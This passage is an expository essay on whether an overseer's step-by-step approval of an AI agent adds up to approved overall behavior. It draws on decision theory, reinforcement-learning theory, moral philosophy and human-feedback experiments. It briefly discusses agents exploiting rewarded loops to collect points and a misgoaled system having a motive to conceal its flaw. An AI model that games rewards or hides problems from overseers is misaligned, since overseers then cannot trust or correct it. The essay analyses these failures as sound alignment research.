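# When Step-by-Step Human Approval Does Not Add Up to Approved Behavior Overall

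## Approving each step and approving the whole

A homeowner hires a builder to put in a new kitchen for $12,000 and asks him to check with her before changing anything. Over the next few weeks, the builder proposes thirty upgrades at about $400 each, such as a quieter fan, deeper drawers, and better tiles behind the stove. She considers each one, thinks it is worth the money, and agrees. The final bill is $24,000. She would have turned down that kitchen at that price on the first day, and she is unhappy with it now.

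Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives everyday examples. One more bite of food gives pleasure without making anyone look fatter, but very many bites will make a person look fatter. One more second of web surfing never stops anyone from finishing a memo, but enough of those seconds will. Each time a retirement contribution comes due, a worker who wants a decent retirement prefers to spend the money on one last indulgence first.

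In those cases one person chooses and lives with the result, while in the kitchen example one party acts and another approves. Some AI researchers have proposed building AI agents on this second pattern. The overseer is the person, group or system whose approval guides the agent. A step is one action that the overseer can rate separately, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps and the states they lead to. The homeowner's trajectory includes the thirty upgrades, the finished kitchen and the bill. Composition, which the kitchen example lacks, is the property that steps approved one by one form a trajectory the overseer endorses.

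### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them), proposed an agent of this kind in 2014. His essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, has two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action available, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version the rating answers the question of how good the action is on a scale from 0 to 1, put to a Hugh who understands the situation and has a few hours to reply. If $\delta(s,a)$ stands for Hugh's rating of action $a$ in state $s$, Arthur picks

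$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,a)],$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would answer.

Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give, so Hugh doesn't have to actually rate anything. This means one Hugh can oversee many agents, and the hypothetical Hugh can think for longer than would be practical in real life, with help from assistants and powerful computers. However, the quality of Arthur's actions is limited because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. An Arthur who plays chess, for example, makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

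Christiano compared this design with a goal-directed agent, which receives a goal and takes whatever actions best achieve it. If the designers give such an agent the wrong goal, a bad decision theory, or bad starting probabilities, it may never correct the mistake. Arthur's design fixes far fewer of these choices in advance. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would most approve of in that situation, which can include changing its own design. Christiano also expected Arthur's failures to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes lackadaisical and Hugh probably notices, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to conceal the problem.

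The overseer can also be simpler, because judging an action takes much less than judging outcomes, which could in the extreme mean evaluating the whole future of the universe. In a follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can steer it well by working out which box is the better bet given what the AI knows, without finding out where the diamond is. Designers could therefore start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale up both together. Christiano acknowledges there that a formal version would still need definitions of the human operator and of "upon reflection". In the original essay, he had already raised a related worry that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities, which is one reason for giving him only a few hours.

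*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) tries to defend the idea of approval-directed agents without relying on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the family of training schemes that Christiano hoped would produce them. The post names two open problems: the AI needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, whose judgments may differ from the real overseer's, and the overseer's limited knowledge may limit what the AI can do. It does not list the question of whether approved actions add up to approved behavior overall.

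### "If Hugh is coherent"

Christiano claims that approved steps add up to approved behavior when he discusses Arthur's internal workings. Arthur has to run calculations to predict Hugh's ratings, and a critic could object that it runs them in pursuit of a goal, which is to predict well. Christiano replies that Arthur can choose its calculations by approval too, running each one because Hugh would rate that decision highly. If Hugh is coherent, he argues, an agent that takes one highly rated step after another will end up with "overall behavior that Hugh would approve of". He compares this to the way steps that maximize some quantity X lead to behavior that maximizes X.

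Christiano does not define "coherent", and he offers the comparison with X in place of a proof. The comparison holds if each step is rated by where it eventually leads, but not if it is rated only by its immediate gain. A hiker who always takes the steepest way up ends on top of the nearest hill, which may be a low one. The hiker reaches the highest summit by scoring each step according to the altitude it will eventually lead to. Christiano seems to intend ratings based on where a step eventually leads, since he tells Hugh to rate one action above another if Hugh expects better consequences from it. But those consequences depend partly on what Arthur does next, and Christiano gives Hugh no rule for what to assume about that.

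He does accept that an agent made of approval-directed parts differs from a single approval-directed agent, because the composite may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He counts this as an advantage, and it can be one if the parts are sound. But it also means that Hugh has to rely on his approval of the parts because he cannot judge the whole.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) formalizes approval for reinforcement learning (RL), the training of agents by reward. If a human prefers that the agent take action $a_1$ rather than $a_2$ in state $s$, then $\delta(s,a_1) > \delta(s,a_2)$, where $\delta$ is the approval value. The preference takes long-term consequences into account, but the approval values only need to rank the actions. The paper assumes that the user knows the environment well enough that taking the most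 approved action at every step also maximizes total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The experiments used a synthetic approval signal that satisfies this assumption, so the agents' good performance is not evidence that a human's approval would satisfy it.

### Endorsing a trajectory before, during and after

Christiano's phrase "would approve of" also leaves open when Hugh does the approving. An overseer can endorse a trajectory before it begins, at each step, or in hindsight, and the homeowner can give a different answer each time. On the first day, she ranks the plain $12,000 kitchen highest. Once work is under way, she always prefers the kitchen with the next upgrade to the kitchen without it, and so ends up spending $24,000. After a year of cooking, she has found that the quiet fan was worth its price and that she never notices the other twenty-nine improvements.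 She now ranks the plain kitchen with the fan highest, at $12,400, which is neither her original choice nor the kitchen she approved step by step.

None of these standpoints is obviously the right one. The planner considers the whole plan but doesn't yet know what the work will reveal. Someone approving a step knows more by then but is considering only part of the plan. A person looking back has the most information, but events may have changed them. The philosopher Michael Bratman still gives hindsight a role in rational planning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he holds that planners should take seriously how they will see matters at the plan's end, and should normally avoid changes to the plan that they will regret. He allows that regret is sometimes misguided, so this is not an absolute rule.

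Christiano's essay has Hugh, the human overseer, judge actions sometimes before they are taken and sometimes afterward. Hugh has a few hours to consider a proposed action, but Christiano also lets the hypothetical Hugh use "the benefit of hindsight". In a version where Arthur, the agent, learns from examples, Arthur predicts the rating that Hugh may enter later. Two faithful implementations of the proposal could therefore optimize for different verdicts on the same step.

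AI judges can score the same step differently depending on how much of the trajectory they see. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models score actions in a simulated household where an agent must, for example, heat a mug and then put it on a table. Each model scored whether an action helped achieve the goal, once with only the history up to that action in view and once with the whole trajectory. The mean score from one model, JEV, rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it saw the whole trajectory, and the other five models' mean scores also rose. This comparison covered only successful trajectories, so the judges may have been crediting the outcome, and scores might well fall on failed trajectories.

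JEV's scores also depended on the question it was asked. In a further test, Liu and colleagues showed it complete trajectories and asked, for each action, whether the task would succeed after it. Actions that completed a subgoal scored 0.63 on average, and actions that changed nothing scored 0.58. When they asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. The question about success has the same true answer at every step of a finished trajectory, so the answer gives very little information about individual steps. An overseer who confuses the two questions will approve many steps that changed nothing because the task as a whole succeeded.

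### Preferences, ratings and decision trees

The later arguments use decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, to describe what a coherent overseer might be. Decision theory starts from preferences, where a person prefers A to B if they find A more desirable or choice-worthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two basic conditions on preferences. They are complete if the person can compare any two options, ranking one higher or both as equal. They are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

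Transitivity can fail for understandable reasons. In an example from the encyclopedia's article on dynamic choice, Jay can take job A, which is very stimulating but badly paid, job B, which is middling in both respects, or job C, which is dull but pays very well. He prefers A to B because the difference in pay is too small to make up for the duller work, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large enough to matter, so his preferences form a cycle.

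No set of fixed numbers can represent that circle, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. By a basic theorem, numbers can represent a person's ranking of a finite set of options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. So an overseer who gives ratings from 0 to 1, as Hugh does, cannot go in circles if each option gets one number and keeps it. But Christiano suggests that in simple environments Hugh rate the best available action 1 and everything else 0, and such a rating only compares the options currently on offer. Suppose Jay rates this way and holds job C. Switching to B gets a 1, then switching to A gets a 1, then switching back to C gets a 1. With a small fee for each switch, he becomes a money pump, someone who pays for what he could have kept for free. The homeowner did something similar when she compared each upgrade with the kitchen as it stood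 that day and never had to score the $24,000 kitchen on its own.

The size of a rating matters too when the agent is uncertain. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Suppose instead that Hugh gives 0.995 for turning back from a sound bridge, but still gives 0 for driving onto one that will collapse and 1 for the right decision in either case. Turning back now has an expected rating of just over 0.995, so Arthur turns back. Hugh's order of preference is the same under both schemes, and only the distances between his ratings differ.

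A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of choices, in which each branching point is a choice, each branch is an option and each endpoint is an outcome. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He first chooses whether to have his crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation, or to sail unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he then chooses whether to continue home or stay on the sirens' island for good. Beforehand, he ranks getting home unrestrained first, getting home tied up second and staying last. Once he hears the song, he prefers to stay. So if he approves of sailing unrestrained because it can lead to his favorite outcome, and later approves of staying, he has approved both steps but ends up with the outcome he originally ranked last.

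Decision theorists distinguish several ways of moving through such a tree. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a myopic chooser as someone who assesses each choice as if it were the only one they would ever make, which is how the homeowner treated her upgrades. A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and takes them into account now, as Ulysses does when he has the crew tie him up. A resolute chooser follows an adopted plan even when they would otherwise choose differently, as the homeowner would have done by keeping to $12,000 through thirty tempting offers. Gustafsson distinguishes myopic choice from naive choice, in which a person starts on the best complete plan without asking whether they will later abandon it. The Ulysses who approves of sailing unrestrained is naive.

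An approval-directed agent is myopic about ratings by design, because it takes the action rated highest now and gives no weight to later ratings. Uesato and colleagues recommend this, arguing that approval already accounts for an action's consequences. The training method in *MONA* (2025) also relies on the overseer's approval for foresight. The trajectory can therefore show sophistication or resolve only if the overseer builds it into the ratings.

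## What a step rating assumes about later steps

Suppose an agent works for an overseer who restores antique clocks. A clock comes in that runs ten minutes slow. The agent can take it apart or leave it alone, and the overseer rates both options before the agent acts. A heap of gears is worth less than a slow clock, so she has to rate taking the clock apart by what she expects to happen to the gears afterward, rather than by the immediate result. That expectation is her continuation assumption.

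Reinforcement learning has a standard way to make such assumptions explicit. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in each state. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the immediate worth of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The Q-value of that action is the total reward to expect from taking it now and following $\pi$ from then on. For a task with $T$ steps left,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

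where $s_0=s$, $a_0=a$, and $\pi$ picks every action after the first. The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and it can equal 1 if the task has a fixed last step. One action has as many Q-values as there are policies that might follow it.

An overseer could plausibly make any of three assumptions about the policy that chooses the later steps. She could assume that the agent will continue in the best way available to it, which gives the optimal Q-value, $Q^*$. She could assume that it will continue as she would. Or she could try to predict what this particular agent will do. *MONA* describes approval as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, which requires one of these assumptions or a similar one. The method also keeps her from using the action's observed results, so she can't wait to see how the work turns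 out before rating its first step.

### An approved first step that leads to a worse result

The clock restorer would reassemble the clock so that it kept perfect time, a result worth 10 to her, so she rates taking it apart at 10. She rates leaving it alone at 6, since a slow clock still runs. The agent takes the clock apart, but it lacks her skill, and the best it can do with the gears is a clock that stops every few hours. She rates that option 2, the highest rating available at the second step. The agent has taken the top-rated action both times and produced a result worth 2, when leaving the clock alone would have been worth 6.

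She ranks the three possible results consistently and never changes her mind about them. Her mistake is to rate the agent's first step as though she would take the second herself, as a chess coach might recommend a sharp sacrifice to a beginner who doesn't know how to follow it up.

The three assumptions lead to the same rating in some situations and different ratings in others. The table shows how she would rate taking the clock apart under each assumption, if she always rates leaving it alone a 6.

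| Situation | Best the agent can do | What the overseer would do | What the agent will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the skill | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| The agent could follow the manual but will ignore it | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| The agent is more skilled than the overseer | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The overseer gets the right number in every row if she predicts what the agent will do, because the agent's actual steps determine the result she gets. But the agent's later steps depend on her later ratings, so she needs to know how she will rate the second step before she can rate the first.

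She can get out of this circle by working backward. The last step has no continuation, so its rating is just its immediate worth. At the step before, she assumes the agent will take whichever last step she rates highest, and so on back to the beginning. If the agent always follows the ratings, they then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right],$$

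where $s'$ is the next state. Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves that the optimal Q-values satisfy this equation and that nothing else does. It also proves that taking the action with the highest optimal Q-value in every state gives the largest possible expected total. So for an agent that reliably takes the top-rated step, predicting what it will do and assuming the best it can do come to the same thing. They come apart if the agent sometimes mispredicts the ratings or fails to act on them, as in the table's second row.

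### Every set of ratings maximizes some total

The restorer's ratings led to a bad result by her own lights, so it is natural to think that the agent was not maximizing anything. The AI researcher Richard Ngo showed that it was. Take any approval function $M$, which gives each action $a$ in each state $s$ a rating $M(s,a)$, and define a reward from it:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

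This reward is the rating of the current step minus the discounted rating of the best step available next. To find its optimal Q-values, put $R$ into the Bellman equation in place of $r$:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

If $Q=M$, the last two terms cancel and both sides equal $M(s,a)$. Since only the optimal Q-values solve the equation, $M$ must be the optimal Q-function of $R$. An agent that takes the top-rated step each time therefore also maximizes the long-run total of $R$. Ngo argued from this that rating single steps does not in itself stop an agent from planning far ahead.

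In the clock example, let $\gamma=1$ and let all ratings be 0 once the task is over. Taking the clock apart has a rating of 10 and leads to a state where the best rating is 2, so its implied reward is $10-2=8$. Putting the clock back together badly has an implied reward of $2-0=2$. The total is 10, more than the 6 for leaving the clock alone, so the agent did maximize the total of $R$. But 8 of those 10 points reward the agent for producing a heap of gears. The overseer doesn't value the gears at 8, and nothing that happens later is worth 8 either.

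The total came to the first rating because each rating that the formula subtracts at one step is added back at the next. This happens whenever outcomes are deterministic and the agent always takes the top-rated step. Everything cancels except $M(s_0,a_0)$, the rating of the first step, so the implied total of an approved trajectory equals the overseer's initial forecast, even if that forecast was wrong.

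So approved steps always maximize some total, but this is a weak guarantee. One of Ngo's critics pointed out that it holds even for ratings drawn at random, because the formula will produce a reward that fits them. For the total to be the overseer's own, the implied reward has to match what she thinks each step is worth, at least on average over the states it may lead to. She can use this to check her ratings. If her best available rating drops from 10 to 2 without any bad luck in between, her first rating assumed a continuation that was never going to happen. When luck plays a part, individual ratings will rise and fall, but apart from rewards already received (and with $\gamma=1$) the changes should average zero.

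Someone can also make the opposite mistake of treating a rating that already includes the future as a reward for the present step alone. Suppose an agent can finish a report now, for a reward of 10, or first spend an hour rearranging its headings, for a reward of -1 and no other effect. The optimal Q-values are 10 for finishing and 9 for rearranging, so an approval-directed agent finishes. An agent that maximizes the sum of its ratings over time would instead rearrange the headings and then finish, for a total of 19, and would rearrange them twice if it could, for 28.

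People who compare pieces of behavior may well be giving ratings of this forward-looking kind. Algorithms that learn a reward function from such comparisons usually assume that people prefer the piece in which the agent collected more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers an alternative, that people prefer the piece with less regret, which measures how far behavior falls short of the best possible. If people judge by regret, the paper argues, the learned reward is approximately the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting optimally from state $s$.

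Treating an exact advantage as a reward does less damage than treating a Q-value as one, because no action has an optimal advantage above 0 and the best action always has an advantage of exactly 0. In the report example, finishing scores 0 and rearranging the headings scores −1, so an agent that maximizes the sum of advantages has no reason to stall.

### When the overseer imagines taking over

Despite the clock example, the policy improvement theorem gives an overseer a reason to rate steps by how she would continue. Suppose she would follow some policy $H$ if she did the whole job herself. If she rates every step accurately by its Q-value under $H$, and the agent always takes the top-rated step, then the agent's expected total from any state is at least as high as hers would have been.

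To see why, suppose the agent takes one top-rated step and then hands the job to her. This is at least as good as her doing everything, because the step she would have taken was one of the options she rated. For the same reason, letting the agent take the second step as well before handing over can't make things worse. If we keep replacing her steps this way, the agent ends up doing the whole job, with no loss at any point.

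The argument holds only if the agent can take the step she would take next. In the clock example, she would reassemble the gears expertly, which the agent cannot do. The theorem does apply if she takes the clock back after the agent has opened it. Her rating of 10 is then correct, because by taking over she makes its assumption about the later steps true.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible result. In the table's third row, the agent could finish the clock perfectly, for a value of 10, but the overseer would finish it clumsily, for a value of 3. She rates taking it apart at 3 and leaving it alone at 6, so the agent leaves it alone. This result is as good as she would have achieved by herself, but worse than the agent could have achieved.

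She can do better by rating again. Her first ratings also covered the gears, in case the agent ever faced them, and there she gave a perfect reassembly 10 and a clumsy one 3. The agent's new policy is therefore to reassemble the clock perfectly if it ever faces the gears. When she rates the first step again, assuming this new policy, taking the clock apart scores 10, so the agent takes it apart. Researchers call this procedure policy iteration. *Reinforcement Learning* shows that with exact ratings and a discount $\gamma$ below 1, each round shrinks the largest gap between the policy's Q-values and the optimal ones to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

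This guarantee depends heavily on exact ratings. According to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), if the estimated value of each state under the old policy is off by at most $\varepsilon$, an agent that acts on those estimates can do worse than the old policy by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is 18 times the largest error. An improvement is certain only if the new policy picks a better action in every state.

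Their remedy is to change the policy gradually. The agent follows the new policy in a small fraction of its decisions and the old one in the rest. Since the ratings assumed the old policy would continue, this keeps the assumption nearly true. Suppose the new choices are better by 0.2 on average in the states that the old policy visits, where the highest possible reward is 1 and $\gamma=0.9$. Under Kakade and Langford's formula, the agent follows the new policy in just 0.5% of its decisions, which guarantees an improvement of 0.005 in the average reward. The rule is very cautious, but it allows some of the new choices to be worse as long as they are better on average.

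### How errors in ratings add up

No overseer will get every Q-value exactly right, so it is useful to know how much her errors can cost over a whole trajectory. The main tool is the performance difference lemma, which compares two policies by looking at one step at a time. For a task of $T$ steps, the lecture notes *Performance Difference Lemma* give it in this form:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi'}(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[A_t^{\pi'}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

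$V^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the expected total from following $\pi$ from the start. The advantage $A_t^{\pi'}(s,a)$ is the gain or loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then following $\pi'$, compared with following $\pi'$ from step $t$ on. The expectation is over the states and actions that $\pi$ leads to. One can prove the lemma by switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ one step at a time and adding up the changes. In the clock example, taking the clock apart has an advantage of $2-6=-4$ relative to acting optimally. If the agent then reassembles it as well as it can, that step has an advantage of 0. The advantages sum to −4, which is the difference between the trajectory's total and the optimal total.

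Now suppose every rating is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal Q-value. Let $a$ be the action with the highest rating in some state and $a^*$ the truly best action there. Then

$$Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,a)\le\big(M(s,a^*)+\varepsilon\big)-\big(M(s,a)-\varepsilon\big)\le 2\varepsilon,$$

because $M(s,a)$ is at least as high as $M(s,a^*)$. Each step therefore has an optimal advantage of at least $-2\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the whole trajectory loses at most $2\varepsilon T$ compared with the best possible one.

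The homeowner with thirty $400 upgrades shows that the loss can be this large. Suppose the upgrades are worthless to her, so each one she accepts costs her $400. If she overrates accepting by $200 and underrates declining by $200, the two options look equally good and she may well accept. Accepting all thirty costs her $2\times 200\times 30=12{,}000$ dollars, which was her entire overspend.

The bound is often too pessimistic, though. An error that shifts all the ratings in a state by the same amount makes no difference, since the same action is still rated highest. The restorer's rating of 10 was 8 points too high, so the bound allows a loss of 32 over two steps, but she lost only 4.

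A more serious limitation is that $\varepsilon$ has to hold in the states the agent actually reaches. An approval-directed agent predicts its overseer's ratings, perhaps with a model trained on her past ratings. That model may be very accurate for the situations in its training data and much less accurate elsewhere. A small mistake can then take the agent into an unfamiliar state, where it predicts her approval less well and makes a bigger mistake, which takes it into an even less familiar state.

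*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this problem for agents that learn to copy an expert's actions. The usual training methods assume the agent will meet the same kinds of states in use as in training, but its own actions help determine which states it meets. Ross and Bagnell show that errors can compound as a result, and that the bound on the agent's total loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

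A simple calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and its task has 100 steps. If it recovers from each mistake right away, it will get 1 step wrong on average. If instead every step after the first mistake is also wrong, it will get about 37 steps wrong on average. Over a 10-step task, an agent that never recovers would get only about half a step wrong on average, so making the task ten times as long makes the expected number of wrong steps about seventy times as large.

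Ratings contain more information than examples of actions to copy, since they can show that one alternative is slightly worse than the best action and another is a disaster. But a model that learns ratings from a limited set of states can go wrong outside them, just as a model that copies actions can. Ross and Bagnell's solution is to train over several rounds of interaction, so that the agent learns from the states its own behavior leads to. For an approval-directed agent, this would mean asking the overseer to rate steps in the odd situations the agent gets itself into, as well as in the ordinary ones she would have chosen.

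### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether to judge an action by the best that could follow it or by what will follow it. Holly Smith introduced their standard example, Professor Procrastinate, in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) made it well known. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, the student will find someone less helpful and get a second-rate job. If he agrees and never writes them, the student will get no job. The professor is able to write the comments, but if he agrees, he won't write them.

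If the three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 2, this case matches the table's second row, in which the agent could follow the manual but will ignore it. Possibilists hold that he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action he can carry out, so a possibilist overseer would rate agreeing at 10. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because declining will in fact turn out better, so an actualist overseer would rate agreeing at 2.

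The best argument for actualism is that possibilism can require people to do things that will lead to disaster. If Procrastinate agreed, he would be doing what possibilism requires, and the result would be the worst one available. This looks very hard to accept when a life is at stake instead of a job. Possibilists usually reply that he has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, and a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write them.

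A friend who knows Procrastinate well should surely tell him to decline, which seems to favor actualism again. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts that the friend should say this but denies that it shows what Procrastinate ought to do. He argues that good advice can be false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what we tell him, we should not tell him to turn right, even though that is what he ought to do.

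Feldman's reply defends possibilism as a theory of obligation, but its concession about advice matters most to an overseer, because a rating is a kind of advice that the agent acts on. If no rating she could give would get the comments written, a possibilist and an actualist can agree that she should rate declining higher than accepting. They will still disagree about whether Procrastinate does wrong by declining.

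The best argument for possibilism is that actualism excuses people from duties merely because they wouldn't fulfill them. Procrastinate, for example, escapes a duty to help the student. The encyclopedia gives a more extreme case. A murderer could easily kill no one today or tomorrow. But if he kills no one today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill no one else. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. An overseer who rated his steps by what he will actually do would have to give her highest rating to a murder, because he is so dangerous. In practice she should look for another option, such as having him locked up.

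Possibilism can be too lenient as well, as an example from Timmerman and Swenson shows. Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he would find tedious, and he could give money to charity tomorrow in either case. If he gave the money, both courses would be equally good overall, but he will give it only if he reads Singer first. Possibilism permits him to play video games because he could still give the money afterward. An overseer who assumes the best continuation would make the same mistake about safeguards. If she assumes the agent will follow the manual anyway, she will see no benefit in having it open the manual before it touches the clock.

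Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they agree with possibilists about the whole course of action. They think Procrastinate ought to decline, and also that he ought to agree and then write the comments, even though he can't do both. They therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. On their view, an overseer could consistently approve the whole course of action and reject its first step, unlike the homeowner, who approved every step of the kitchen upgrades but rejected the whole.

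It may seem unfair to give someone two obligations that he can't jointly meet, and Jackson and Pargetter themselves insist that an ethical theory must leave everyone able to meet all their obligations. They answer that Procrastinate can still avoid doing wrong. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the comments if he agreed. If he did agree and write them, he would have no obligation to decline.

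*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) objects that this works only if there is a definite fact about what he would do. Suppose instead that he might write the comments but is very unlikely to. Even if he does write them, he was unlikely to when he agreed, so he still ought to have declined. The post concludes that his only real obligation is to decline, and that agreeing and writing the comments would merely be a good thing to happen. Its reason is that people act on reasons one action at a time and can't perform a whole sequence at once. Q-values can handle the uncertain case. If he has a 5% chance of writing the comments, agreeing is worth $0.05\times10+0.95\times2=2.4$, well below the 6 for declining. An overseer should rate agreeing higher only if the chance is above 50%.

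The result also depends on which options the overseer compares. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) stresses that evaluating options differs from choosing which options to evaluate. The encyclopedia illustrates the danger with a man who could go to work, gamble at home, or kill someone at home, and who will kill someone if he doesn't gamble. Gambling seems right when compared with not gambling, although going to work would be better than either. An overseer who can only approve or reject a proposed step always makes this kind of comparison, and her answer depends on what the agent would do if she said no.

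Some philosophers look for a middle position based on what a person can bring about by deciding now. On Douglas Portmore's version, securitism, a future action is an option only if the person could ensure it through intentions he can form now, without having to hold any attitudes he shouldn't. Procrastinate should therefore agree if firmly resolving today to write the comments would lead him to write them, and decline if he would let the student down whatever he resolved. Critics object that securitism, like actualism, can require terrible acts from people with bad enough characters. Timmerman defends a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". The practical one takes people's failings into account, so it can require an act that is still wrong if doing it keeps the person from doing something worse later.

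The clock restorer could apply Portmore's test. Before she rates taking the clock apart, she can tell the agent to follow the manual, then test the agent on a cheap clock. If it still follows the manual after taking that clock apart, she has good reason to rate the step at 10.

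## Training AI systems on step ratings

Developers can train an AI system on an overseer's ratings of its steps in two ways. The system can learn to take the highest-rated step each time, as an approval-directed agent does, or to maximize its total rating over the whole task. These methods can lead to very different behavior. In the report-writing example, an agent that took the highest-rated step each time finished the report, while an agent that maximized its total rating kept rearranging the headings.

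The right method depends on what the overseer means by a rating. If she only means that a step was correct, the agent shouldn't be able to earn more reward by repeating it, just as a student can't earn extra marks by answering the same exam question again. Psychologists have tested what people mean when they reward and punish.

### Dogs that walk in circles

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner, and a garden covered the other four tiles. The dogs had to learn to reach the house by the path and stay out of the garden. Each person watched 24 dogs take one step each, which together covered every possible move. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing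 and praise in between. The researchers coded the responses from −1 to 1.

Most people rewarded steps along the path and punished steps into the garden. These ratings let a dog gain points by walking in circles. Suppose praise is worth 0.5 points and a scolding −0.5. A dog can earn 1.5 points for three steps along the path, lose 1 by turning off through two garden tiles, and earn another 0.5 for stepping out of the garden, back at the start. Each lap gains it 1 point. Going straight home earns 2 points and ends the exercise, so a dog that wants the largest total should first do as many laps as it can, while a dog that always takes the highest-rated step goes straight home.

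Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, or a rewarded loop. People's feedback for one lap added up to 1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

They didn't assume that scoldings would put the dogs off. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer 2019 report on the same people, Ho, Cushman and colleagues write that 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, exactly the mixture in a lap, to no feedback at all.

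Ho and colleagues tested whether people would correct their feedback once they saw a dog exploiting it. They had 180 people each train a dog that learned from their responses over ten rounds. Some dogs treated feedback as information about which steps were correct, and people taught these dogs the whole task. Other dogs tried to maximize their total reward. These dogs learned to stay on the path, but people couldn't reliably get them to go into the house. People didn't reduce the rewards these dogs were exploiting. They even gave slightly larger rewards to the dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them.

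The task was possible, since simulated trainers that gave a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for wrong moves taught every kind of dog. People also had trouble teaching reward-maximizing learners when the dogs made no random moves and when the learners were preschool children instead of dogs.

People do cut back on praise when a learner has mastered a task. In another experiment, the dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever people did. After it had behaved perfectly for seven rounds, the average value of a lap was 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. But people seem to have been responding to the dog's competence, because they did not cut back on praise for the dogs that exploited them.

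So the ratings people naturally give are better suited to an agent that takes the top-rated step than to one that adds the ratings up. But they don't always work for an agent that takes the top-rated step. In the original experiment, 16 of the 39 people tended to reward any step onto a path tile, even one leading away from the house. If forward and backward steps get the same rating, the agent has no reason to go forward.

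### Which extra rewards are harmless

Engineers ran into rewarded loops much earlier. In 1998, Randlov and Alstrom were teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. To guide its learning, they gave it extra rewards for making progress, a technique called reward shaping. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect those rewards forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. First give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Then, for each move from $s$ to a next state $s'$, add the reward

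$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent is paid for the change in potential, with the discount $\gamma$ applied to the new state. Over $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

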